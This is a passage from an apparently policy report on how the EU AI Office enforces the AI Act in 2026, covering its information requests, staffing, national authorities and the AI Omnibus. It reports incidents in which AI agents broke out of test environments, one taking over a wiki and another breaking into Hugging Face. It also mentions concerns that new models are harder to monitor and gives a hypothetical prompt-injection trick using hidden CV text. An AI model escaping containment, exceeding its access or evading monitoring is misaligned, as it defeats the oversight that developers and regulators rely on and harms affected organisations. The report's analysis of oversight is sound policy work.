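A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored the Commission's informal questions.

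Several outlets reported that more than 30 companies received information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives that figure for companies in the US, Europe and Asia but does not break it down by subject. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, says it refers to the copyright requests. The figure therefore covers companies that received some kind of request, not just frontier developers questioned about safety. The number of those developers is not public and is probably much smaller, since the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

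It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in August, and by mid-September the Commission still had not said. Mondaq (2026) says that they and Google DeepMind reportedly received requests about cybersecurity tests, safeguards and their plans for models that break containment. Other accounts suggest they may not have. Virkkunen said that only some of the most advanced developers had received requests, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with others. Cornelißen cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

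The second version seems more likely, because the Commission had been in close contact with both companies since July and the questions Mondaq describes resemble those the Commission is known to have asked them later. If so, the Commission sent no formal questions in August to the two developers with the most serious incidents because they were already talking to it. That makes some sense, since there is little point in demanding information a company is already providing. But answers to a formal request carry more weight than statements in a friendly meeting, because they are given under the threat of a fine.

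The AI Office also seems to be using this power more gently than it has to. The Act appears to allow a fine for ignoring a first request. According to Euractiv, though, the Commission sends a second request to a company that hasn't replied, and the company faces a fine only if it ignores that one too.

### A warning and two speeches

On 11 September, after the wiki case, a journalist at the Commission's daily briefing asked about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

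Regnier was describing what the law allows and announced no plan to use those powers. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. A recall could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the unreleased research model. The warning was probably meant to make the companies answer questions more fully, and it could do that even if no recall was imminent.

By then the criticism was also coming from within Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own party. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-moving technology. He said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). He also complained that the Commission had neglected the question of who is liable when AI causes damage. In September Sergey Lagodinsky,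 a Green member, had asked the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it reads the exemption for testing (MLex, 2026).

The Commission does not seem to have answered Voss directly. It said more generally that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), which drew on AFP. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

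This does not really answer the criticism, because Voss was complaining about the pace and quality of enforcement, and a good law can still be enforced slowly. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who co-chairs the Parliament's AI working group with Benifei, agreed with the Commission that the Act already provides the powers, but wanted the Commission to use them and to give the AI Office more staff.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told a special meeting of the Scientific Panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. On 14 October, she told an AI summit in Dublin that the office had "started enforcing these rules" and that its requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

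Neither speech named a company, as Constantin points out. On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Some later accounts, including Bot Mutiny's, merged the speech with the Euronews report and said Virkkunen had disclosed that both companies received requests.

Euronews also reported that the AI Office moved from talks to formal requests because it found that the documents both companies had voluntarily handed over about the incidents were insufficient. On 31 July a Commission official had said that the Commission would see whether a more formal follow-up was needed. If the requests went out in early or mid-October, as later reporting suggests, the decision took nine to eleven weeks.

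### Questions about every escape

On 25 November, the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies that had received the AI Office's requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents". According to the notice, panel members had contributed questions. The AI Office asked about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

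A day earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) had summarised a report by the news service Rapporteur that the Commission wanted more information from the two companies. A spokesperson described the same questions and one more, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether the spokesperson was describing new requests or giving a fuller account of those from October.

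The request covers every escape, which goes further than anything the companies are known to have volunteered. Suppose a developer has announced three incidents and knows of five more that did no damage. The Code doesn't clearly oblige it to report those five, but if it omits any of them when answering a formal request for all incidents, its answer is incomplete and it risks a fine. The request therefore partly fills the gap in the reporting rules that the wiki case exposed, at least for these two companies and the period it covers.

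The Commission takes the view that the Act becomes enforceable when an escaped model affects the EU market, so whether it has a case may depend on whether the EU was affected. Hugging Face is American, and the locations of the three organisations in Anthropic's case may also matter.

Only the question about monitoring concerns the future. Developers rely on monitoring to notice when an agent has left the environment it is supposed to stay in. If new models really are harder to monitor, a company could miss an escape and truthfully report that it knows of none. By asking now, the AI Office may learn how far it can trust future incident reports.

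### The planned proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Its unnamed sources said the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc reported that a spokesperson had said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

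As of 6 December, the planned proceedings had been reported only in the press. The report was plausible because the Commission had already found the voluntary documents inadequate, had asked detailed questions about what the companies had changed, and did not deny that it was preparing a case.

A case about the Hugging Face break-in would have a timing problem as well as the dispute over research. The break-in happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The small-business association, quoted by Soares, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence". OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for something that was over by 2 August. The Commission could answer that OpenAI had the same duties in July, but the Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August or later.

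Asking what the companies have changed since the incidents may help the Commission make a case. If a developer learned in July that its test environment leaked and was still running similar models in it in September, the Commission could base its case on the September testing. This is only a guess about the Commission's strategy, but it would explain why it asked about current practice as well as the incidents.

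### Orderly escalation or dependence on disclosure?

On a favourable reading, the AI Office has escalated its use of its powers step by step. It sent the first requests 22 days after its powers began, turned to the two companies with known incidents once their voluntary documents proved inadequate, involved its scientific advisers in drafting the questions, and was reportedly ready to open proceedings after about four months. Each step produced material for the next. This caution also makes sense because the regulator's first case will test the scope of a new law, and both companies can afford to challenge any mistake in court.

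The AI Office's record on detecting incidents is less impressive. There is no sign that it discovered any of the four itself. It heard about two from the developers, and outside researchers revealed the other two. The small-business association wrote that almost everything known about the Hugging Face case came from the company responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, so victims are a second source, but it could not tell whose agent had broken in until OpenAI came forward.

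In November several civil society groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to escalate from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines.

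Verification would not solve the problem that Martino Lena (2026) describes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. A taxonomy like this would help the AI Office compare companies, but outsiders would probably gain more, because the Code already requires signatories to justify their criteria to the office. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

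The EU can already check some models itself rather than relying entirely on companies' word. Besides ENISA's work on the American models, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are testing Chinese models with downloadable weights alongside American and European systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Anyone can run a downloadable model, so these tests don't need the developer's permission. But testing measures what a model can do, so it would not have revealed that an agent had escaped from an American company's test and taken over a German-language wiki.

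The AI Office has to depend partly on developers to disclose incidents inside their laboratories. Aviation authorities also learn of most near misses from airlines and crews. They can rely on those reports because hiding a near miss is risky when someone else may report it or inspectors may find it. The AI Office has begun to create that risk for developers with formal questions and a whistleblower tool, but it has not yet carried out its own inspections. It could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Because that model is on sale in the EU, the AI Office could demand access to it without first settling whether the Act covers unreleased models.

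## Does the AI Office have the staff and skills it needs?

The AI Office employs about 145 people, roughly 40 of them in the unit that supervises frontier models. That is probably enough to question a handful of companies closely and run one or two formal cases. It is too few to independently check most of what the companies say about their models, so the office relies heavily on outside experts and the companies themselves.

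### How many people work on frontier models

The most detailed count comes from a Commission official, who told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff in six teams. The AI safety team, which deals with the most capable models, had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The other half of the staff work on other tasks, such as promoting AI research and innovation.

Other counts of the safety team are close to this one. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) gives 36, and the New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, gave about 40 in September. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in the year that the team had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Departures or different definitions of staff could easily explain these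 gaps. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for the safety and compliance teams, one fewer than the official's figures.

The outlier is an Associated Press story of 31 July, in which McNeil reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people". The figure probably refers either to the 38 people already in the safety team or to 38 extra posts that the Commission had requested, which still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In either case, the office almost certainly did not gain 38 new staff that week.

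The extra posts may also do less for frontier supervision than their number suggests. The Commission requested them in November 2025 with its AI Omnibus proposal, for new duties that concern AI systems, not models. It estimated that those duties would take 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could find within the office. In July 2026 it advertised about 40 contract jobs for 2027 in the safety and compliance teams, and these may well be the same posts. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) does list evaluating general-purpose models among the tasks, so some of the recruits should work on models. In it, the Commission also reserves the right to postpone or cancel the hiring.

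The office's budget is less clear. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites a starting figure of €46.5 million from the think tank Center for Future Generations. The Commission planned to spend a little under €8 million on the Omnibus duties in 2027, most of it moved from the EU's existing AI programme. Neither amount shows how much computing power the office can afford for its own tests. The staff figures also leave out help from other parts of the Commission and do not show how many of the 34 compliance staff spend their time on frontier models.

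The office took about two years longer than planned to reach its present size. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). That December, Voss counted about 85, only around 30 of whom were implementing the AI Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It had only 145 the following July, so it either missed that target or lost many staff.

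### What the work demands

The AI Office can read Model Reports itself. As a rough estimate, if ten companies each sent three full reports and three updates a year, the Office would receive 60 documents. If two specialists each spent three weeks on every document, the reading would take 360 working weeks, or about eight people's time for a year. A careful reader can spot a missing test or a conclusion that the results do not support, but not a bad result that the company left out.

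The AI Office needs outside help to test models. A good test of whether a model helps novices grow a virus needs biologists, a safe way to handle the answers and a comparison group that works without the model. A cyberattack test needs a realistic practice network and people who can tell whether the model couldn't do the task or held back. The Commission can now demand the access to models that it lacked in the spring, and the office wants its own staff to design and run evaluations, but a team of 38 is unlikely to include specialists in all these fields.

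Claims about computing power are easier to check. Take a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations for a training run, just under the threshold for systemic risk. The office can ask how many chips the provider used, for how long and at what share of their full speed. The answer might be 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) at 40% of full speed:

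10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

The reported figure is therefore far too low, and one engineer could discover this in an afternoon. But all the numbers come from the provider, and a dishonest provider could make them consistent with each other. Invoices from the company that rented out the chips would be harder to fake. The Commission would have to get them through the provider, because Article 91 does not let it question that company.

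Security claims are much harder to verify. To stage the kind of attack the Code describes, with ten professionals working for several months, the office would need more than a quarter of its safety team to test one company. It could hire a security firm instead, but it will probably rely mostly on audits the provider commissions. The 2027 job advertisement includes roles for specialists in security auditing and the protection of model weights, who could at least judge the quality of these audits.

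When an AI agent escapes, the provider holds most of the evidence, including the agent's instructions, the logs of its actions and the design of the test. Any victim outside the company may have its own logs. Investigators can compare the two sets and question staff about any contradictions, which takes skill but not a large team. If there was no outside victim, there is no second set, and the AI Office would have little chance of noticing that someone had edited the provider's logs.

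Defending its decisions in court is the task the Commission is best prepared for. Its Legal Service, which is separate from the AI Office, has defended competition decisions against large technology companies for decades. The AI Office still has to build a case file that survives scrutiny, and it is looking for lawyers with investigative experience and paralegals to organise the evidence. Technical evidence is likely to be the weak point, because a company can have the people who built a model argue that the Commission misread a test, and the Commission will need experts who know enough to answer them.

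### Outside experts

The Scientific Panel's 60 members cost the AI Office little, but the office can call on only a small part of their time. If each member gave two days a month, the panel would do as much work as six or seven full-time employees. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out the panel's rules, provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests. A member who suspects that a model is dangerous and investigates on their own initiative therefore apparently has to build the case for a qualified alert without pay.

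Panel members also can't freely see what companies have told the office. A request for information on the panel's behalf needs the support of a third of its members, and the office can refuse it. These limits protect trade secrets, but they also make it difficult for the panel to find a problem the office has not already noticed.

At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be citizens of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else. No more than three can come from any one of those European countries. These rules give the panel broad legitimacy within Europe, but they exclude some strong candidates, because many leading specialists in the field are American or British.

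So far the panel has provided advice, such as its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, but no testing capacity. According to the European Commission, its members were still scoping their first projects on 23 November, covering evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. If the Commission appoints members to evaluate a model, it must take them off any panel task on which they could no longer be impartial as a result.

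The office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. The European Commission announced his appointment in August 2026 and said he would support work on testing, evaluation, innovation and AI adoption. Applications for the post had closed in December 2024, so the office went more than a year and a half without a lead scientific adviser.

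The most dependable help may come from other EU bodies. The Joint Research Centre provides the panel's secretariat with the AI Office and works with ENISA to test downloadable models. The Centre's scientists already work for the Commission, so the AI Office does not have to find them on the small market for independent evaluators.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. During their two-year term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations, which it does not have to do for other outside evaluators. The ban does not cover earlier jobs, so an expert could leave an AI developer and join the panel a month later.

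Banning everyone who has recently worked for a developer would go too far, because it would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are trained and protected. Simon Möller, an early member of the AI Office's safety team, came from Google. It seems more sensible to publish all declarations of interest and keep experts away from cases that involve a former employer. The jobs that experts take afterwards also need attention. EU staff rules let the Commission restrict some jobs that former employees take within two years of leaving, but outside evaluators face no similar restriction.

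### Pay and hiring

The AI Office can't match what AI companies pay. Transformer found that the office's job advertisements in 2025 listed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed at a low rate. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the office little room to offer more.

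Pay is only part of the problem, since the office has recruited good people at these salaries. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute. But candidates must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under political pressure to balance nationalities. Recruits also have to move to Brussels, and many European specialists prefer London, Paris or the United States.

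Hiring is also slow. The Commission advertised its first jobs for technology specialists in March 2024 and was still filling them nine months later, according to its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Uuk told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Slow hiring is easier to fix than low pay, because the Commission could shorten its own procedures without matching other employers' salaries.

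The jobs planned for 2027 offer little security either. They start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. So an investigator who joins in 2027 and opens a case in 2031 may have to leave in 2033, while the company's appeal is still before the courts.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger technical team for studying advanced AI than the AI Office does, but it has no enforcement powers. The job advertisement *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* calls the institute the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. Most of the figures in the comparison below come from Transformer, and the British pay range comes from the institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*.

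| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of a safety team of about 40 | About 90 |
| Starting budget | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Advertised pay | $55,000 to $120,000 | 65,000 to 145,000, presumably in pounds |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
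| Access to models | Can demand it since August 2026 | Depends on the developers' consent |

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, attributes its speed to a decision to free it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU could partly copy this, for example by paying more for a few technical posts. The table makes the AI Office look somewhat weaker than it is, because British staff can spend their time on research, while the office's staff also have to prepare legal cases.

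The British institute's lack of legal powers may even help it get access. A developer that shows it a dangerous flaw gets expert advice and risks no fine, whereas showing the same flaw to the AI Office may give the office evidence against the developer. But a developer can stop cooperating with the institute whenever it likes, and would be most tempted to when it had something to hide.

The two bodies could share some of the work. According to Christoph, an international network that includes the EU, the UK and the United States is developing common methods for evaluating models. If the UK has already built a good test for cyberattack skills, the AI Office does not need to invent another. The Office would still have to repeat the test before using the result against a company, because the company would be entitled to challenge the evidence.

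### Would 160 people be enough?

Pour Demain, a think tank, concluded that the AI Office's planned staff and budget appear inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports this conclusion without the workload estimates behind it, so the figure is best read as a rough indication of how many people are needed. In December 2024 Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance teams. In May 2026 he and four other members, from several political groups, warned the Commission that the office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

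The European Commission is more confident, saying that the office had established the "structures and competencies" it needed before its powers took effect. That may be true of the procedures, but the Commission has also requested more posts, which suggests that it does not consider the current staff sufficient for all of the office's work.

The office could reach 160 people if that number includes both teams. They had 72 people in July 2026, compared with the roughly 30 Voss counted working on the AI Act in December 2024. Those counts may not cover quite the same jobs, but they suggest growth of about 26 people a year. At that rate, the total would reach 160 in late 2029. If Pour Demain meant only people who work on models full time, the office is much further behind.

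The best argument that a smaller team could cope is that it has few companies to supervise. Touzet of SaferAI estimates that only about 35 people work on enforcement, which is one reason for the advice to concentrate on the leading developers. If there are ten such companies, the safety team has nearly four people for each, which is enough to know a company's reports well and notice when its answers change.

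The AI Act also leaves much of the work to the companies, which have to test their own models and document the results. If a company cannot produce the results of a required test, the office can establish a breach without running any test itself. The first formal requests, in August 2026, showed that a small team can, with little effort, make many companies prepare answers, although staff then have to read them.

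This shifts the effort to the companies, but the Commission must still prove that a company broke the rules before imposing a fine. It can easily prove that a test is missing, but proving that a test was badly designed is harder because experts can disagree about what a good one would have looked like. A company with a large legal department can also answer a short request with thousands of pages.

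Spot checks would let a small team oversee more models, if the office could do them well. In a hypothetical case, a company could save €5 million by skimping on its tests, and the office thoroughly examines one model in four without saying in advance which. If the examination always exposed the shortcut and led to a fine of €100 million, the expected fine would be €25 million, and the company would do better to run the tests. If the examination exposed only one shortcut in five, the expected fine would fall to €5 million, the same amount the company saved by cheating. The numbers are invented, so the example proves little about any real company, but it shows why hiring 40 more people would help much less if few of them could run a demanding evaluation.

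A small team is most vulnerable when several things go wrong at once. If a formal case needed eight people for a year, half of them technical, cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would occupy 16 of the 72 staff, which seems manageable. Five such cases would take 40 people, including 20 technical specialists, about half of the safety team. The office would then have to neglect routine reading of reports and test results, its best chance of noticing a problem before it becomes an incident.

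## What do national authorities and the rules for high-risk systems add?

National authorities supervise most of the AI products that people use, which should leave the AI Office free to concentrate on the models behind them. So far, national authorities add little protection against frontier risk. Several countries have been slow to appoint one, and the strictest rules for AI products do not apply until December 2027. In July 2026, the AI Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of the products closest to the frontier, such as ChatGPT.

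### Who acts on a faulty hiring tool

Suppose a firm in Madrid sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer in Lyon uses the software. It runs on a large model from an American developer. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so once the rules apply, the Madrid firm will have the duties of a high-risk system provider, even though it did not train the model. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that a business may take on these duties just by configuring or fine-tuning a general-purpose model for such a use.

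Now suppose the firm instructed the model to mark down applicants with career gaps, and women who took parental leave end up near the bottom of the list. This fault is in the tool, so the French market surveillance authority can handle it without the AI Office. Anyone, including a rejected applicant, can report a suspected breach to the authority. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can examine the provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties.

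A fault in the model is harder to deal with. Applicants might discover that invisible text in a CV telling the model to rank them first works in every hiring tool built on that model. The French authority can still make the Madrid firm fix its tool or stop selling it, because the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for the system's robustness. But it cannot order the American developer to change the model. Only the Commission can act against the developer, and it would first need a legal ground.

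The Act's rules for models require the developer to tell the Madrid firm what the model can and cannot do and, for the most capable models, to reduce large-scale risks. They do not require a model to be fair or hard to trick. A developer that documented the weakness honestly may have complied fully, and the firm would then have to work around the problem or find another model.

Information should pass between the two levels in several ways. Article 25 requires the Madrid firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the firm needs, and the AI Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. If the French authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for it under Article 75(3). The office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

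The Act is vaguer about when the AI Office must inform national authorities. If the Office discovered the invisible-text trick in its own tests, no provision clearly sets a deadline for warning France. One place to share such findings is the AI Board, where national representatives meet the Commission. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Board's September 2026 meeting covered recent incidents and cooperation on market surveillance.

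### How ready the national authorities are

Each country needs at least one market surveillance authority, and a notifying authority to approve and monitor the outside bodies that certify some high-risk products. It must also name a single point of contact. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this role in *Single Point of Contact* as the central link to the AI Office and the other countries' authorities.

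Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their national authorities. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified a contact point. The Commission's list that spring also had eight names, with those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain marked as awaiting a final national decision.

A fuller count by the Future of Life Institute dates from 17 June 2026:

| Status | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
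| Both kinds of authority appointed | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A bill, an announcement or only one authority | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Of the five most populous countries, only Italy had finished. Germany's bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament and Poland's still had to go through the upper house, so more countries have probably finished since.

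Even the institute's count of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark because a Danish law in force since August 2025 named the Agency for Digital Government. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from 6 August, says that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. The 2025 law may cover only some of the Act's duties, which would explain both accounts.

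The evidence on Austria is clearer. Its Green party, Grüne (2026), complained on 30 July that the government had still not presented a bill, a year after the deadline. The party is in opposition and has an interest in criticising the government, but the institute also counted Austria as having no authority in June. The Commission can take a country to court over such a delay, though this would be slow.

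An appointed authority may still be ineffective. Hungary chose its Minister for Enterprise Development. The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial, which is difficult for a minister whose job is to help business. Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies. This brings in people who know medicines or banking, but each body also needs someone who understands AI.

All 27 EU countries have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities. These bodies can ask to see companies' documentation, but under the AI Omnibus their requests now go through the market surveillance authority. In June, Austria had 19 such bodies but no market surveillance authority to receive their requests, so they had to rely on their powers under other laws.

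These gaps matter more for job applicants than for frontier risk, because the Commission supervises the models itself. The AI Office mainly loses what it could learn from complaints about products. If complaints in four countries described the same strange behaviour, the authorities might trace it to a shared model before the developer reported anything.

### What the AI Omnibus gave the AI Office

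The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the duties of model developers in place. The law firm Cooley lists these duties among the parts of the Act that did not change. The amendments affect who supervises AI systems and what powers those supervisors have.

The AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, and of those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates this change to 2 August 2026. The original Act had already given the office powers over systems that a company built on its own model. The change added corporate groups and platforms, made the office's role exclusive and spelled out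 its powers.

There are important exceptions, summarised in CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. They include AI in regulated products, certain high-risk systems, and some systems for policing, border control, finance and the courts. The results can be surprising:

| System | Who supervises its maker |
|---|---|
| A hiring tool that a Madrid firm builds on another company's model | National authorities |
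| The same tool, built by the model's own developer | AI Office |
| The same tool, built into LinkedIn | AI Office |
| Safety software for a power grid, built by the model's own developer | National authorities |
| Diagnostic software in a medical device, built by the model's own developer | National authorities |

National authorities always supervise companies that use another company's system. If an employer in Lyon misuses a hiring tool made by the developer of the underlying model, the French authority deals with the employer and the AI Office deals with the developer. France can ask the office to investigate the developer, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

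The office also gained the power to inspect, which it lacks for models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can get help from the police if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

The AI Office could arguably use these powers to learn about a model, because the AI Omnibus restricts the use of the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the rules for models. If inspectors in Dublin were checking whether a company's chatbot tells users that it is an AI, and found emails about a skipped weapons test on the underlying model, the AI Office could, on the plain wording, use the emails in a case about the model. The company would object that the inspection had a different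 purpose. In competition cases, the EU courts let officials open a new investigation based on evidence they found by chance, but don't let them go looking for such evidence. The AI Office would probably be safest using the emails as a reason to send a new request under Article 91.

This indirect route also has practical limits. The office must justify an inspection with a question about a system, and until the high-risk rules start, it can mostly ask about banned practices and transparency duties. Officials also can't enter premises outside the EU, so a developer like Mistral, based in Paris, is far more exposed to inspection than an American company that trains its models in California and has mainly sales and policy staff in Dublin.

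The AI Office will also receive reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems under its supervision. It must forward them to the country where the provider or its representative is based. If one of these systems injures someone in Poland and its American provider has a representative in Ireland, the office must inform Ireland, but the text does not expressly require it to inform Poland.

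The office has a role before release in one narrow area. It is now responsible for the outside checks that some high-risk systems under its supervision, mainly biometric ones, need before sale. However, certified private bodies will carry out the checks, and the provider will pay for them.

### The case for the delay

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI inside regulated products. The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the standards a major implementation challenge that contributed to the extension.

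Standards matter because the high-risk rules are general. The Act will require the Madrid firm's tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a standard, the firm cannot know whether misjudging one applicant in 20 is acceptable, or even what counts as misjudging an applicant. It might spend a year on tests and then find that the eventual standard requires different ones. A large company can afford to do the work twice, but a small one may decide not to sell the tool in the EU.

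The recitals of the AI Omnibus also mention the delay in setting up national authorities. If the rules had started in August 2026, a careful firm in Austria would have paid to comply while nobody checked its competitors.

Both problems were real, but public bodies caused much of the second one. Governments that missed their own deadline by a year gave companies a reason to ask for more time. The EU also had an alternative to waiting for standards, because the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late, but according to the recitals, those were late too.

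The new dates may not solve the problem either. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the rules to when standards became available. But as Paul, Weiss explains, Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready. This was probably the better choice, since an open-ended link would have let slow drafting postpone the law almost indefinitely. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies can make the same argument.

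The delay will also last longer than 16 months for some products. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and Cooley notes that the exemption applies to a whole type of system, not just to units already sold. If the Madrid firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design to new customers for years. The exemption may end sooner for tools built on frontier models, because developers regularly retire old models and replacing the model inside a tool is arguably a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

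### Does the delay matter for frontier risk?

Most high-risk uses have little to do with weapons or loss of control, so postponing the rules for hiring or exam scoring barely affects frontier risk. Critical infrastructure is the main exception. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent built on a frontier model to keep its grid within safe limits. The high-risk rules would require human oversight, automatic logs and protection against attempts to manipulate the agent. The AI Act requires none of this until December 2027. EU cybersecurity law still applies to the company, but it was not written with such agents in mind.

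The logs would be particularly useful after an incident, because investigators would not have to rely on the developer's records alone.

The EU could have postponed the rules for hiring tools and kept the original date for critical infrastructure, where a failure could do far more damage and the operators are used to regulation. But power grid operators also need to know which tests are sufficient, so the missing standards would have caused trouble there too. A short list of minimum requirements, such as keeping logs and making sure a person can switch the agent off, would have been a reasonable compromise.

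Centralising supervision should help more. Before the AI Omnibus, authorities in several countries could have investigated the same chatbot, each asking the developer for the same documents and reaching different conclusions. Now one office can examine the chatbot, the model underneath and the incident reports together. This helps because many frontier risks depend on both the model and the system built around it. For example, a model that can write an attack becomes much more dangerous when its developer connects it to tools that can carry the attack out.

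But the same small office has to do the extra work. The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The AI Office supervises Grok, the chatbot built into the platform X, and regulators including the Commission had already opened investigations over its sexualised images. Such cases are urgent and simple for the public to understand, so they could easily crowd out slower work, such as checking a developer's tests for biological weapons risk.

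The AI Omnibus helps the office somewhat by letting national authorities inspect companies on its behalf or lend it experts, and by letting it recover its costs from companies that have broken the rules. The law also requires that the office get adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee any money. A recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the jobs advertised for 2027 are temporary.

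On balance, the AI Omnibus probably improves the handling of frontier risk slightly, provided the office gets the extra staff. If it doesn't, the new duties could leave it less time for models than before. In either case, national authorities remain responsible for critical infrastructure, the high-risk area that matters most here.

### Where the Digital Services Act overlaps

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission enforces them. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules.

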